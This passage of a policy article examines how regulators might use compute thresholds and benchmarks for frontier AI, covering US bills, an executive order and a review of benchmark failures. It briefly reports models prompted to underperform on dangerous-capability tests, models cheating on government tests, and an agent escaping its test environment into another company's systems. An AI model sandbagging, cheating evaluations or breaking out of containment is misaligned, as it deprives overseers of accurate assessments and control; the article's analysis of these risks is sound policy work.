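This has already weakened the thresholds American lawmakers prefer. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the original version of the FRONTIER Act in Congress set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, as did a Utah bill that failed this year. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer operations than that to train, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer.

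Such laws could still have covered Anthropic. In a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov notes that "most" is consistent with the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, using more than 10²⁶. The Utah bill applied to developers that train models above the threshold, so one large model could have brought in the whole company. A law that applied only to the models above the threshold would leave out the company's other models.

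Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish thinks a training compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs can miss capable models if used alone, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. The company expects this to cover more of its own models than its rivals', because it believes it trains more efficiently, so the advice looks less self-serving than most lobbying.

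OpenAI's proposed safety standards would use pretraining loss, the logarithm of perplexity. Kaplan, too, objects that this measure leaves out reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures from Kaplan's comparison. A lower loss means better prediction, and the capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
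|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A legal limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Total training computation at least includes reinforcement learning, but it doesn't account for better algorithms. A benchmark can detect an improvement from any source if it tests the right ability and the testers get the model to perform well.

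Computation and benchmarks each miss different models, so a law can reasonably cover any model that exceeds a threshold on either. This would include some harmless models, which is tolerable if the only consequence is more testing. Letting a low benchmark score exempt a model with a high computation figure would be riskier, though a provider contesting the EU's presumption might hope for that. Kaplan also wants regulators to consider tests of whether models can evade monitoring, how much AI speeds up research, and reports from auditors working inside the companies.

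### What the Commission's researchers found

Eriksson and colleagues work at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, although they write that their views are not the Commission's. They reviewed about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 on problems with benchmarks, more than half of them published in 2023 or later. They sorted the problems into nine groups, ranging from poor documentation to dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

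A model could meet an accuracy requirement and still perform poorly on the patients who need it. One AI model scored highly at identifying collapsed lungs in X-rays by detecting chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat the condition. Hospitals need the model for untreated patients, who have no drain, and its performance fell by more than 20% when images with drains were excluded.

Safety scores can also mislead regulators. A study cited by Eriksson and colleagues found that many popular safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability. A company could therefore train a more capable model and present its higher safety score as progress on safety, a practice that critics call "safetywashing". If a law accepted such a score as proof that a developer had reduced a risk, the developer could comply by making its model more capable.

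Developers can also lower a model's scores deliberately. In a 2024 experiment, researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while doing as well as usual on harmless ones. They also showed that a developer could train a model to reach a chosen score. A regulator therefore can't assume that a low score reported by a developer reflects the model's full abilities, though the experiment doesn't show that any company has manipulated its scores this way.

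Outsiders often lack the means to check benchmark results. In another study, only four of 24 leading language-model benchmarks came with scripts for repeating the published results. Developers of only nine of 30 models had reported how much the training data overlapped with the test data.

In their review, Eriksson and colleagues warn against "disproportionate trust" in benchmarks and conclude that benchmarks can't be the only or main source of the assurance policymakers want. They call for standard methods of judging whether a benchmark deserves trust, rather than a single official benchmark. They also warn regulators not to rely on citation counts for this, since researchers often cite a benchmark simply because others do.

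The review can't show how common these failures are. It includes only publications that were mainly about problems, found by starting from well-known critiques and following the citations, so it leaves out benchmarks that worked well. It is still useful to a regulator choosing a test, who needs to know what can go wrong with it.

### Government testers

A government that runs its own tests depends less on what companies choose to publish. The UK AI Security Institute's Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, which tracked models over several years, found that they completed apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time on average, up from about a tenth in early 2024. Such a trend helps officials see when a danger is growing and a new rule may be necessary, but an average over many models can't show whether a particular one is safe to release. The institute's staff also have to read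 the records of individual tests because models sometimes cheat.

On 2 June 2026, US President Trump signed an executive order that used a benchmark to determine which AI models were eligible for government testing. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, government agencies would build a classified benchmark, and the National Security Agency would set the score at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers could then volunteer to give the government up to 30 days' access before release. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days.

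The order concerns hacking ability, and David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, understood it as applying only to models that bring a big jump in that ability. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* quotes him as excluding "incremental version numbers". But if each new version of a model gained three points on the benchmark, five versions would gain 15 points without any of them counting as a jump. A rule based on a fixed score would cover the version that crossed it, so it matters a lot which rule the agencies adopted.

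The White House's framework for testing AI models was still not public on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The White House shared a draft with the leading companies in July, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The framework met its deadline of 1 August, but officials would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

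Classifying the test questions prevents them from leaking into training data and keeps a detailed hacking test away from attackers who could learn from it. But it also stops outsiders from auditing the questions, as they did with SWE-bench. The government could keep the questions secret and still publish the score that triggers testing, the test conditions and the test's margin of error.

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord in which each company promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord is not legally binding and sets no detailed technical standards for what auditors must test. On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards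 for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The auditors may therefore start work a month before those standards exist.

### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals for regulating the most advanced models, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them.

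| Bill | Who would test | What a developer would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards to meet |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Enough to win approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | That the model meets government standards before internal or public use |

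The July version of FRONTIER would have required developers to publish information about their models, write plans for managing severe risks and report safety incidents (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). It would also have let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if the government showed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Under MONITOR, developers need approval before they can release a model.

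This difference matters most when there is little evidence. Suppose a model fails all five attempts at a step in making a weapon. Five attempts are too few to show whether the model is dangerous or safe. A government that has to prove danger would probably have to allow the release, while one that demands proof of safety could refuse it.

SAFE would also require tests before a company uses a model internally. An incident in July shows why that could be important. During a test, an OpenAI agent broke out of its isolated environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. One of the two models the agent was using was an advanced internal prototype, which a rule about public releases would not have covered. Because the break-in happened during a test, earlier testing alone would not have been enough, and government evaluators would also need secure places to work.

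SAFE is also the only one of the three bills that directly addresses the pace of AI progress. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow or what goes into developing them. A limit on capability growth would be very hard to enforce with current measures. METR's estimates of Anthropic's speed-up varied widely with the method of analysis, and a company accused of breaking a limit would pick the analysis that cleared it. A limit on computation would be easier to check, but companies could still speed up capability growth by improving their algorithms.

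Most of SAFE's measures would take 18 months to start. If time horizons kept doubling about every 130 days, as METR found for recent models, they would grow about 18-fold in that time. Evaluators would probably have to replace many of today's tests before they could use them under SAFE.

People also disagree about who should do the testing. Andrew Freedman, head of the organisation Fathom, supports FRONTIER because AI is hard to measure and moves faster than law. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, he calls for a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a proposed release gate, says that government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new private industry because there are only about five leading laboratories.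 It adds that the gate's effectiveness would depend on the agency's capacity to test every new model.

The case for government testing seems stronger for catastrophic risks. If developers choose and pay their verifiers, a lenient verifier may get more business. Holding verifiers responsible for outcomes can correct this when failures are frequent and small, as with faulty appliances, but it works badly when the first clear failure might be a disaster. However, the government would have to hire enough skilled testers, and the companies it tests can usually pay them more.

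### Whether regulators can do without benchmarks

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that regulators need a common measure and that the alternatives are worse. Without tests, regulators would have to rely on companies' assurances or on the amount of computation used to train a model. Companies describe their models in different terms and have an interest in how regulators judge them, while measuring computation misses models that perform well with less of it. Even a flawed benchmark can show that one company's model is very different from the rest, provided every model is tested on it.

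This reply is convincing for deciding which models a rule covers, because a mistake there does little harm and closer testing can correct it. A common benchmark would also make some forms of manipulation harder. Developers want high scores to attract customers and may want low scores to avoid regulation. If customers and regulators look at the same test, a developer can't easily advertise a score of 75% and report 55%. This doesn't help with tests of weapons knowledge, because no company advertises a high score on those.

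Benchmark scores alone are a much weaker basis for blocking or approving a release than for choosing which models to examine further. Drug regulators don't approve a medicine because it did well in a single laboratory test, and AI regulators can likewise combine benchmarks with trials of what people achieve with a model's help, attempts by experts to get around its safeguards, and a review of what the model did during the tests. This takes longer, but regulators need to do it for only a few models if they screen with a quicker test first.

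Regulators could also standardise test conditions before they agree on which test is best, since access to tools alone can move a model's score across a cut-off. A rule could specify the tools, the token limit, the number of attempts and who runs the test, and require the tester to report a margin of error. Different companies' scores would then at least come from tests run under the same conditions. If researchers found a fault in the questions, the regulator could replace them without rewriting the rest of the rule.
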